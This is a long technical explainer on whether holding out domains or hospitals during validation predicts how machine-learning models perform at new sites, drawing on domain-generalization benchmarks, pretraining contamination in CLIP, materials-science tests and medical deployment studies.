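Zaveri compared the models chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation with those chosen by ordinary validation, over five training runs each. The changes below are in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

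| Dataset | Hidden domains | Wins | Losses | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.444 | +2.725 | −0.658 |
| SVIRO | 10 | 3 | 7 | −0.251 | +2.553 | −4.272 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | 5 | 9 | +0.097 | | |

The 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.685 to +0.960. The change is positive when the two datasets get equal weight, but a plain average over the 14 domains is −0.05. The rule needed 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for ordinary validation.

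In all 14 cases, the rule's choice had a better held-out score than ordinary validation's choice. This was guaranteed or nearly so, because the shortlist always includes ordinary validation's choice. Only five of the 14 choices were also better in the hidden domain. Of the eight choices that ordinary validation had ranked second to eighth, five were better there and three were worse. All six that it had ranked ninth to sixteenth were worse. Zaveri noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so a rule with a shorter shortlist would need a new test.

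An earlier experiment in the same paper also found no benefit. It used PACS and a collection of product reviews, and chose settings by a score that weighted the average held-out domain and the worst one equally. With the better of two search methods, accuracy changed by −0.12 points on PACS (interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05).

The study's scope is narrow. Both image experiments used one small pretrained network with most of its layers frozen, and trained it for only 200 steps. The classifiers were weak on Terra Incognita, with balanced accuracy between 20% and 32%. Two datasets are also few for a claim about rules in general. The study doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent, because the interval allows for a gain of almost a point, which would matter to many engineers. And because the frozen rule combines held-out domains with ordinary validation,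 the study tests whether held-out domains add something to ordinary validation, not how they would do alone.

### A high correlation can still pick the wrong winner

For VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured how all 64 settings performed in each hidden domain, so the entire ranking can be checked. The first two columns give Spearman's rank correlation between each validation score and accuracy in the hidden domain. *Regret* is how many points the chosen setting falls short of the best of the 64, averaged over the eight hidden domains.

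| Validation score | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, Office-Home | Regret, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| Leave-one-domain-out average | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.063 |
| The same average minus the standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 |

Leaving domains out ranked the settings better than ordinary validation did on Office-Home, but worse on VLCS. Although the third score had the lowest average correlation of the three, its regret was about half that of the plain leave-one-domain-out average.

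This is possible because a rank correlation uses the order of all 64 settings, while the choice depends only on which one comes first. If a score ranks the settings perfectly, except that it moves the twentieth-best to the top, the rank correlation is still 0.991, but the engineer deploys the twentieth-best model. A high correlation can come mostly from separating bad settings from decent ones. This is useful, since the median setting was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below the best, depending on the hidden domain. But any reasonable validation score can do it, and the methods differ mainly in how they order the good settings.

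The regret figures are somewhat too high for every method. Each setting's accuracy comes from only two training runs, so the best accuracy among the 64 settings is partly due to luck.

### Why leaving domains out doesn't help more

One explanation is that each round trains on fewer domains than the final model. With four domains, one of them hidden, the rounds train on two and the final model on three. The best setting for two domains may not be the best for three, and Colored MNIST is an extreme example. But this can't be the main explanation everywhere. In SVIRO, the rounds train on eight types of car and the final model on only one more, yet the frozen rule still lost in seven of ten cases. The fixed validation domain also didn't help with the real clinical data, where the model wasn't retrained at all.

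Noise is probably a larger part of the problem when there are few domains. Suppose one setting is a point better than another across the population, and each setting's accuracy varies by a further four points from domain to domain for reasons peculiar to that setting. The better setting then gets the higher average only 62% of the time with three held-out domains, 70% with nine, and 96% with a hundred. Ordinary validation has little noise of this kind, so it will nearly always choose the setting that is clearly ahead on familiar data. If the other setting is better across the population, that choice is wrong, and collecting more images won't correct it.

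Differences between training runs add more noise. When Zaveri repeated the final training with five random seeds, whether the frozen rule's choice or the ordinary choice did better changed with the seed in 11 of the 14 hidden domains. Using a single validation domain makes the problem worse. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) warns that results then depend heavily on which domain is used.

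More training runs and more domains of the same kind reduce noise, but they don't help if the available domains are unrepresentative. In the clinical experiment with the artificial shortcut, the validation domain was useful because the shortcut no longer worked there. In Colored MNIST with −90% hidden, the shortcut still worked in both visible domains, so averaging over more domains like those two would have made the wrong choice more certain. None of these experiments separates the three explanations cleanly. Zaveri lists all three as plausible and doesn't claim to have established any.

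For an engineer with three or four domains, ordinary validation is a sensible default for choosing among similar settings. The case for validating on held-out domains is stronger when there is a specific reason to think one of them resembles the place of deployment. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the domain or domains closest to it to choose the model.

### A poor chooser can be a good estimator

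The leave-one-domain-out score can still be a useful estimate of the *level* of performance. Suppose twenty settings would all score between 79% and 81% at the fifth hospital. A score that is off by up to three points can't rank them, but the hospital can use it to estimate roughly how well any of them would perform. Another score might rank them perfectly but overestimate them all, placing them around 95%.

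Zaveri's first experiment happens to show this. For each way of choosing a model, the table compares the selected model's validation score with its accuracy in the hidden domain. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over four hidden domains and ten repetitions.

| | PACS | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation: score of the winner | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| Its accuracy in the hidden domain | 73.5 | 83.1 |
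| Held-out domains: score of the winner | 65.6 | 79.5 |
| Its accuracy in the hidden domain | 73.4 | 82.7 |

The two methods chose almost equally good models, with a slight edge for ordinary validation. But on PACS, the ordinary score was 21 points too high, while the held-out score was 8 points too low. The ordinary score of 94.4% implied about one error in eighteen images, but the actual rate was more than one in four. On the reviews, the ordinary score was 4.7 points too high and the held-out score was 3.2 points too low. The held-out score was bound to be pessimistic because it gave extra weight to the worst domain and came from networks trained on one fewer domain. As in the ECG study, the scores could be off by much more than these averages for any single hidden domain.

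## Do the held-out domains resemble the ones that come later?

In the ECG study and in Zaveri's experiments, the domain that stood in for a new site came from the same small collection as the validation domains. A real fifth hospital may not resemble the company's other four. Trusting the score means assuming that all five are random draws from one population, and that assumption can fail in two ways. The held-out hospital may be so similar to the training data that the test is easier than deployment. Or the held-out hospital and the fifth hospital may differ from the training data in different ways, so that a model handles one difference but not the other.

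### Domains the network has already seen

Engineers usually build an image classifier by taking a network that someone else pretrained on a large collection of images and *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on their own images. Leaving out hospital D keeps D's images out of the fine-tuning but doesn't change the pretraining. If the pretraining collection contained images like D's, D isn't really a new domain.

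Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for this problem in DomainBed, where researchers usually start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photos. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every layer, with *linear probing*, which freezes the network and trains only a new last layer. A linear probe relies mostly on what the network learned from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on hidden domains, in percent. FID measures how much the statistics of two image collections differ, in this case each domain and ImageNet.

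| Hidden domain | FID | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real-world photos | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product shots | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

In the three domains closest to ImageNet, fine-tuning the whole network on the training domains made it perform worse. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that information about the test domain leaked in through pretraining. They also cite another explanation, that fine-tuning on a few domains can damage features that were already good. Under either explanation, a high score on these domains reflects the pretraining more than what the network learned from the other domains.

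They propose two changes to the protocol. The first is to start from random weights or from *self-supervised* pretraining, which uses images without their labels. The second is to test each trained model on several hidden domains, because tuning a model to several test domains is harder than tuning it to one. On three domains of NICO++, choosing settings with the oracle beat ordinary validation by 1.26 points when each domain could have its own setting, but by only 0.72 points when all three had to share one.

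Under the new protocol, the ranking of ten training methods changed. With one type of network, the method RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. Some of this change is probably noise, since the methods in fifth to ninth place were within 0.7 points of one another. Also, self-supervised pretraining removes only ImageNet's labels, so the network has still been trained on the photos.

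### Sketches from the web

The problem grew when researchers began to pretrain on images from across the web. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, classifies sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet. This may be because it generalizes from photographs or because its training data included many sketches.

An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. But deleting copies of the test sketches leaves millions of other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this *domain contamination* and tested its effect:

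1. They labelled 19,000 random web images as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) or ambiguous.
2. They used these labels to train classifiers, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images picked for each category belonged there.
3. They ran the classifiers over 200 million web images and obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.
4. They trained CLIP from scratch on the photographs alone, and again on sets of the same size that included renditions.
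5. They tested every version on standard test sets, after using the classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

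Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training data contained none. The photographs-only model did slightly better than the others on photographs, so it was not weaker in general. It also generalized to some extent, since its 17.8% accuracy on renditions is far above chance with hundreds of classes. The random web images matched the mixed sets fairly closely, although the classifiers estimated that only 8% to 14% of them were clear renditions. A modest share of a style in the pretraining data seems enough to make that style familiar.

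These results all come from one small version of CLIP. But the loss was about the same for every training set from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would have made up for the missing renditions.

### DomainBed split in two

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how much DomainBed scores depend on pretraining. They used CLIP, which is trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between each test image's vector and that of its correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". They dropped images that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few that scored above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21 into poorly aligned and well-aligned images.

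The table shows percent accuracy in the hidden domains, averaged over five datasets. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to the original CLIP.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model also trained on the hidden domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The last row drops by 15 points, so the poorly aligned images are harder even for a model trained on their domain. CLIPood drops by nearly 28 points, so its gap to the last row grows from 6 points to 19. On Terra Incognita, CLIPood got 19.9% of the poorly aligned images right, while the model trained on the hidden camera got 83.2% right.

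Some of the drop follows from how the split works, because poor alignment means that CLIP already had trouble matching the image to its label. But the split doesn't explain why fine-tuning on several other domains reduced the drop so little. Poor alignment also doesn't prove that similar images were missing from the pretraining data. When Teterwak and colleagues searched that data for the nearest match to each test image, the similarity of the match predicted accuracy only weakly. How well CLIP had learned an image mattered more for accuracy than whether the pretraining data contained a similar one.

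The company's held-out score is a poor guide to the next hospital when the two hospitals differ in this respect. If the held-out X-rays come from a public collection, they may be in the pretraining data, while the next hospital's private archive is not. As a rough illustration based on CLIPood's two averages, the same trained model would score about 79% on a domain where 80% of the images are well aligned, and about 68% on one where 40% are.

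In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make CLIP forget a domain, because retraining it without that domain takes a lot of compute. They trained it until its features for DomainNet images were hard to tell from its features for random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned images. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet in several ways. MIRO, a method that keeps features close to those of the pretrained network, beat plain fine-tuning by 4.3 points on ImageNet's own test photos but lost to it by 19.4 points on a set of renditions. Staying close to the pretrained network is a poor strategy when that network lacks the relevant knowledge. The forgetting was crude, though. Accuracy on clip art fell only from 64.3% to 53.0%, and the model also got worse on many datasets it was not supposed to forget.

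### Leaving out an element

A held-out group can resemble the training data even when the model has had no pretraining. Materials scientists often test a model by leaving out a chemical element, which seems demanding because the training data contain no bonds with that element. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests of this type on three databases. In each test, they removed every material with a given property, such as containing magnesium or having a cubic crystal structure. They then trained a model on the rest and predicted the removed materials' *formation energy*, which is the energy change when elements combine into a compound.

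They scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse. On one database, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. Even boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so for 68%.

This is probably because most of these models receive an element as a set of attributes, such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, and a left-out element usually has neighbours with similar values. A language model that read element names as text did worst in most of these tests, although it had done well in ordinary validation.

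Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions, and for hydrogen and fluorine R² was below zero. To find out why, Li and colleagues mapped all the materials using the model's internal features and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds fell in well-covered regions, compared with only 13% of the oxygen compounds when they left out oxygen. R² was above 0.9 for that 13% and close to zero for the other oxygen compounds.

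They describe predictions in covered regions as interpolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a stricter definition, which counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new example lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. When the data have many dimensions, generalizing requires extrapolation in this sense even if the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The strict definition therefore can't separate magnesium from oxygen, but density can do so imperfectly.

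Suppose a tester had left out four elements at random. If 85% of elements pass, all four would pass about half the time, and the tester might conclude that the model can handle any new element. That forecast would be right for most elements but badly wrong for hydrogen. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. On the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 materials to a million made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times as large, while the error on familiar materials kept falling.

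ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values. A chemist could use the predictions to rank candidate materials, but not to determine their energies accurately.

### New inputs and changed correlations

A held-out domain can be new in every sense and still be the wrong test. *OoD-Bench* gives formulas for the two kinds of shift that it distinguishes. Let z stand for features that don't determine the label, such as the colour of a stain or the presence of a chest tube. Let p be the distribution in the training domains and q the distribution in the new one. S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the two, and T contains the values that occur in both. Then

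diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both run from 0 to 1. If every slide at the fifth hospital has a stain that no training hospital uses, the diversity shift in stain is 1. If half its slides do, the shift is 0.25.

An example of correlation shift is a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label in 10% of training images and 90% of new ones. Given either colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, so the absolute changes add up to 1.6. If each colour makes up half the images in both domains, the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both domains.

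Real features don't come labelled this way, so *OoD-Bench* estimates the shifts. It trains a network to predict which of the two domains an example came from, using its image and label, then applies the formulas to the network's features. For the Colored MNIST example, this gave a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0.00. The estimates for the tumour images, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita were mostly diversity shift.

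*OoD-Bench* then compared 15 training methods with ERM on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's error bar, and lost a point for each dataset where it trailed ERM by more than that.

| Method | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
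| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 |

These are the only methods that finished ahead of ERM on either group, and none did so on both. The evidence for this pattern is thin. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to zero, so a method could gain a point there by scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. VREx and Group DRO have positive scores only because of Colored MNIST, where Group DRO reached 32.5% and ERM 29.9%, both worse than guessing. Still, the table gives good reason not to assume that success on one kind of shift carries over to the other. For example, a classifier that copes with new stains may still fail when a shortcut's link to the label changes. The table doesn't establish that helping with one kind of shift hurts with the other.

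### Benchmarks that disagree

Even among datasets built to expose shortcuts, results often don't carry over from one to another. Bell and colleagues compared published scores for 22 training methods on eight benchmarks. They used *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated overall.

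They suggest three tests of a benchmark. ERM should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one model by ERM and another that gives small groups more weight, and compute

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ERM model)]

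A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. A copy of Waterbirds with city and countryside backgrounds also had a K of 1.32.

They advise someone with a new dataset to compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. They tried this on eight datasets, treating each as new. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the method chosen this way with that of the method that had the best average over all valid benchmarks.

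| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Best on average, % | Best on closest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | Waterbirds copy | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Waterbirds copy | Waterbirds | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Colored MNIST | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds copy | 85.57 | 86.68 |
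| Dollar Street (household objects) | NICO++ | 58.81 | 59.25 |

The closest benchmark led to a better choice in five of the eight cases, but most of the gains were small. The loss of 7.7 points on MetaShift was larger than all the gains combined, so following the advice lowered the average by about half a point. It is sensible to expect a similar test to be a better guide, but a single number may not capture similarity well enough. Computing K also requires a label for the suspected shortcut on every example.

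### Held-out questions that share a shortcut

Language models have the same problem, and here researchers have directly checked held-out datasets against known shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. All were trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. Earlier work had found that such models take shortcuts such as choosing a phrase close to words that also appear in the question.

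For each of five shortcuts, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it doesn't, and measured how much each model's accuracy dropped from the first set to the second. They used these drops to rank the models from least to most reliant on shortcuts. They then ranked the same models by accuracy on five other question-answering datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution tests, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings.

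| Dataset used to rank the models | Kendall's τ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 94% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 89% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (ordinary validation) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

The study reports 0.81 for TriviaQA elsewhere. It covers too few models for the differences among the top four rows to mean much, but the gap between those rows and the bottom two is much larger. Someone who chose a model by its accuracy on NaturalQuestions would have learned almost nothing about shortcuts, and less than they would have from ordinary validation.

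One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts, so accuracy on them doesn't show whether a model relies on one. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same five shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts don't fully explain the results, because TriviaQA was the second-worst dataset to train on and the best to test with. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that formatting also matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so accuracy on them may mostly reflect how well a model handles the unusual format. The company would have a similar problem if it held out a hospital with blurry images, because the score there would mostly measure tolerance of blur.

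The comparison covers only shortcuts that someone had already found, and a dataset that misses these five might expose others.

### What a tester can check beforehand

The company can detect some of these problems before deployment. It can measure how much the images from each held-out hospital differ from those of the other three and, once the fifth hospital sends unlabelled images, how much those differ from the training data. Suppose that between 80% and 95% of the images at each held-out hospital fall in regions that the training images cover well, but only 30% do at the fifth. The held-out scores then measure performance on an easier task than the one at the fifth hospital, much as a test on magnesium would if the model were needed for oxygen.

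Some measures of distance between domains predict error much better than others. Simple distances barely predicted it in the DomainBed experiments by Vedantam and colleagues. Son and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Their measure of how unusual the images were had a correlation of only −0.10 with the results, but a measure of how unusual the class labels were reached −0.61, and the average of the two reached −0.76. They chose the average using the same 33 datasets, so it might do less well on others. None of these measures can detect a change in how features relate to labels if the new domain's images look familiar. Detecting that change requires labelled data, which the correlation-shift formula uses. The company can apply the formula between its own hospitals to see whether they differ in this way.

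Exposure in pretraining is harder to check, because model developers often don't publish their training data. Searching for copies of the test images is not enough, as the CLIP experiments showed. Using images taken after pretraining ended is not enough either, since the pretraining data may include older images of the same kind. The company can still test the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. If the model already does well on the held-out hospital but poorly on a small labelled sample from the fifth hospital, the held-out score is probably too high. Where possible, it is better to hold out a hospital whose images have never been public.

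The company can also check whether scores at one held-out hospital predict scores at the others. It already has a score for each of its twenty settings at each of the four hospitals, so it can choose the setting that scores best at hospital A and see how it ranks at B, C and D. In the materials tests, the result of this check would have depended on the kind of group left out. When Li and colleagues left out crystal structures, the models ranked much as they did in ordinary validation. When they left out elements, the ranking varied by element, and a random forest that was among the weakest models in ordinary validation came first or second on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

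If results at the four hospitals don't predict one another, there is little reason to expect them to predict results at a fifth. Agreement among the four is weaker evidence, because their results will also agree if the model relies on a shortcut that works at all of them. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) recommends choosing the test to match the intended use, after finding that accuracy on familiar molecules doesn't always track accuracy on new ones. So if an emergency department will use the X-ray classifier on untreated patients, the company needs to hold out untreated patients, even if they all come from hospitals already in the training set.

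## What happened when tested models reached new sites

To check a leave-one-hospital-out score properly, researchers would have to publish it, deploy the model at hospitals outside their collection, and measure its performance there. Complete records of all three steps are very rare. Tests on stored data from outside hospitals are more common. Other studies audit models that hospitals adopted without an earlier multi-site test, leaving no held-out score to compare with the result.

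Often a study reports only the leave-one-domain-out result, with no later test at a new site. *Prediction of severe sepsis-associated acute kidney injury incorporating immune-inflammatory profiles* left out each of five hospitals in turn. The AUC averaged 0.900 and ranged from 0.875 to 0.951, and the study describes performance as "independent of site-specific factors". Five scores can't show that, since the earlier formula for a new domain gives a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.99 for the AUC at a sixth hospital.

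### From stored records to live use

In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) come closest to a complete record of a model's testing and live use at new sites. Their model estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They trained it on 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it on 1.8 million past admissions at 21 hospitals in other states. They then ran it live at the same 21 hospitals for 205,946 new admissions.

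| Hospitals | AUC, stored records | AUC, live |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| First health system | 0.861 | 0.855 |
| Second health system | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Third health system | 0.807 | 0.817 |

When the model went live, its score changed by no more than 0.010 at any health system, while scores differed between systems by up to 0.065. The overall score fell even though two of the three systems improved, probably because the system with the lowest score accounted for 80% of the live admissions but only 53% of the stored ones. The new model outperformed its predecessor and two simpler warning scores on stored records, and all four ranked in the same order live.

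This is good evidence that a hospital's stored records can predict its live score, but weaker evidence about a hospital that has supplied no records. From the first two systems alone, the researchers would have expected an AUC of about 0.87 at the third, which is 0.06 too high. They also did not publish a leave-one-hospital-out score, because they tuned the model by ordinary cross-validation.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes some of the model's developers, reported an AUC of 0.895 for the same model. The National Early Warning Score, a fixed formula, scored 0.831 in that study and 0.766 on the stored records above, so most of the difference between the model's scores probably comes from the patients or the scoring method.

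### Epic's second sepsis model

In 2022, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a new model for predicting sepsis. The company told researchers in a video meeting that the model had reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then measured its live performance over 227,091 hospital visits.

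| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's range was a fair guide to the AUC, if anything slightly low. The range could not be used to set the alarm threshold, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. On the model's 0-to-100 scale, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory but would have caught fewer at Michigan.

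Each of the four health systems had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so none was entirely new to the model. Wong and colleagues therefore can't tell how it would perform without fine-tuning. They also ran Epic's original model silently in the background. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model beat it at every site.

The AUC also depended on whether the researchers scored hospital visits or individual predictions. The figures in the table count each visit once. When the researchers instead scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. A buyer comparing a developer's figure with a local one needs to know that both use the same method.

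### Leaving out whole intensive-care databases

Intensive care studies report more leave-one-out scores, all from stored records. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used four databases covering 334,812 stays: one from the Netherlands, one from Switzerland, one from a Boston hospital and one from 208 US hospitals. They left out each database in turn, trained a model on the others, and compared it with a model trained on the left-out database.

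| Prediction and test database | AUC, trained on the same database | AUC, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury, Netherlands | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis, 208 US hospitals | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |

Five of these six drops are between 0.03 and 0.05, but the drop for kidney injury in Switzerland is 0.14. That drop would have been hard to predict from the other databases, because their own leave-one-out scores for kidney injury averaged 0.83, compared with the Swiss score of 0.68.

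The same comparison across all four databases, forecasting each one's score as the average of the other three, gives a typical error of 0.02 for deaths, 0.03 for sepsis and 0.07 for kidney injury. This only roughly imitates a real forecast, because the models behind the other three scores had all trained on the database being forecast. Still, the same four databases gave a useful forecast for deaths and a poor one for kidney injury.

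A stable score can also hide a loss in performance. A sepsis model trained on the 208 US hospitals scored 0.749 there and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 there. The first model's score didn't drop because Boston's patients were easier to predict. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also training a model on the outside data, where there is enough of it, to show what score was achievable.

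The models trained on several databases also tended to overestimate risk in the database left out. This poor calibration is unsurprising because the share of patients who died ranged from 5.5% to 15.8% across the databases.

Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, used largely the same databases, so their study is not independent confirmation. For each database, they combined the warnings of models trained separately on the others. The average AUC was 0.847 on familiar databases and 0.761 on new ones. With the alarm set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, the share of correct alarms fell from 39% to 29%, and the typical warning time fell from 3.7 hours to under two hours.

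### The wider record of outside tests

Reviews of medical AI also find that performance falls on outside data, though they mostly compare outside tests with ordinary validation. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that a third of the studies it covered had tested their models on outside data, and AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a larger review of deep learning studies, almost a quarter of which reported a drop of more than 0.10. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all six models did worse on outside data, and the largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears.

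These reviews show how far ordinary validation overestimates performance, but not whether leaving out hospitals would have given a better forecast, as it did on average in the ECG study by Leinonen and colleagues. Performance doesn't always drop, either. *Artificial intelligence based multispecialty mortality prediction models for septic shock* tested one model on four outside groups of patients. The AUC was lower than in internal validation for one group (0.662) and higher for the other three (0.784 to 0.808).

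A test at many hospitals gives a better idea of how much accuracy varies between sites. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) tested OrthoPilot, a system built on language models, on 6,796 past cases from 60 Chinese hospitals. Accuracy on closed-ended questions averaged 72.8%, against 82.0% on the developers' own benchmark, and ranged from 46% to 94%. With about 113 cases per hospital, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 19 points, so most of the 48-point range probably reflects real differences unless many of the hospitals contributed very few cases. The competing systems ranked in the same order as on the developers' benchmark, so an engineer could have used that benchmark to choose among them, but it could have greatly overstated the accuracy at a particular hospital.

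Prospective evidence is still scarce. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies of sepsis models still use past records and that researchers often reuse the same public datasets. Several tests that appear separate may therefore use data from the same few hospitals.

### Where scores held and where they fell

In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how prediction models performed on familiar and new populations across several medical tasks. They had AI agents build models and trained simple baselines themselves. They rescaled every score so that an uninformative prediction gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, which turns an AUC of 0.868 into 0.736. The percentages below show how much of the familiar-population score remained on new populations.

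| New population | Simple baseline: score | Share kept | Models built by Codex: score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer patients in a separate trial | 0.372 | 100% | 0.385 | 99% |
| Breast-cancer patients from a later period | 0.724 | 99% | 0.745 | 103% |
| Intensive-care deaths at new US hospitals | 0.736 | 99% | 0.751 | 100% |
| Sepsis at a new hospital system | 0.199 | 52% | 0.231 | 52% |
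| The same, with 500 labelled local patients | 0.248 | 65% | 0.299 | 67% |

At the new hospital system, sepsis models from the baseline and all four agents kept between 41% and 63% of their score, while models predicting intensive-care deaths kept nearly all of theirs.

One likely reason is the number of hospitals in the training data. The models that predict deaths were trained on many of the 208 US hospitals in the database described above, while the sepsis models were trained on one hospital system and applied to a second. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with so many hospitals, almost every new one resembles at least one in the training data. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no drop for hospitals in the South.

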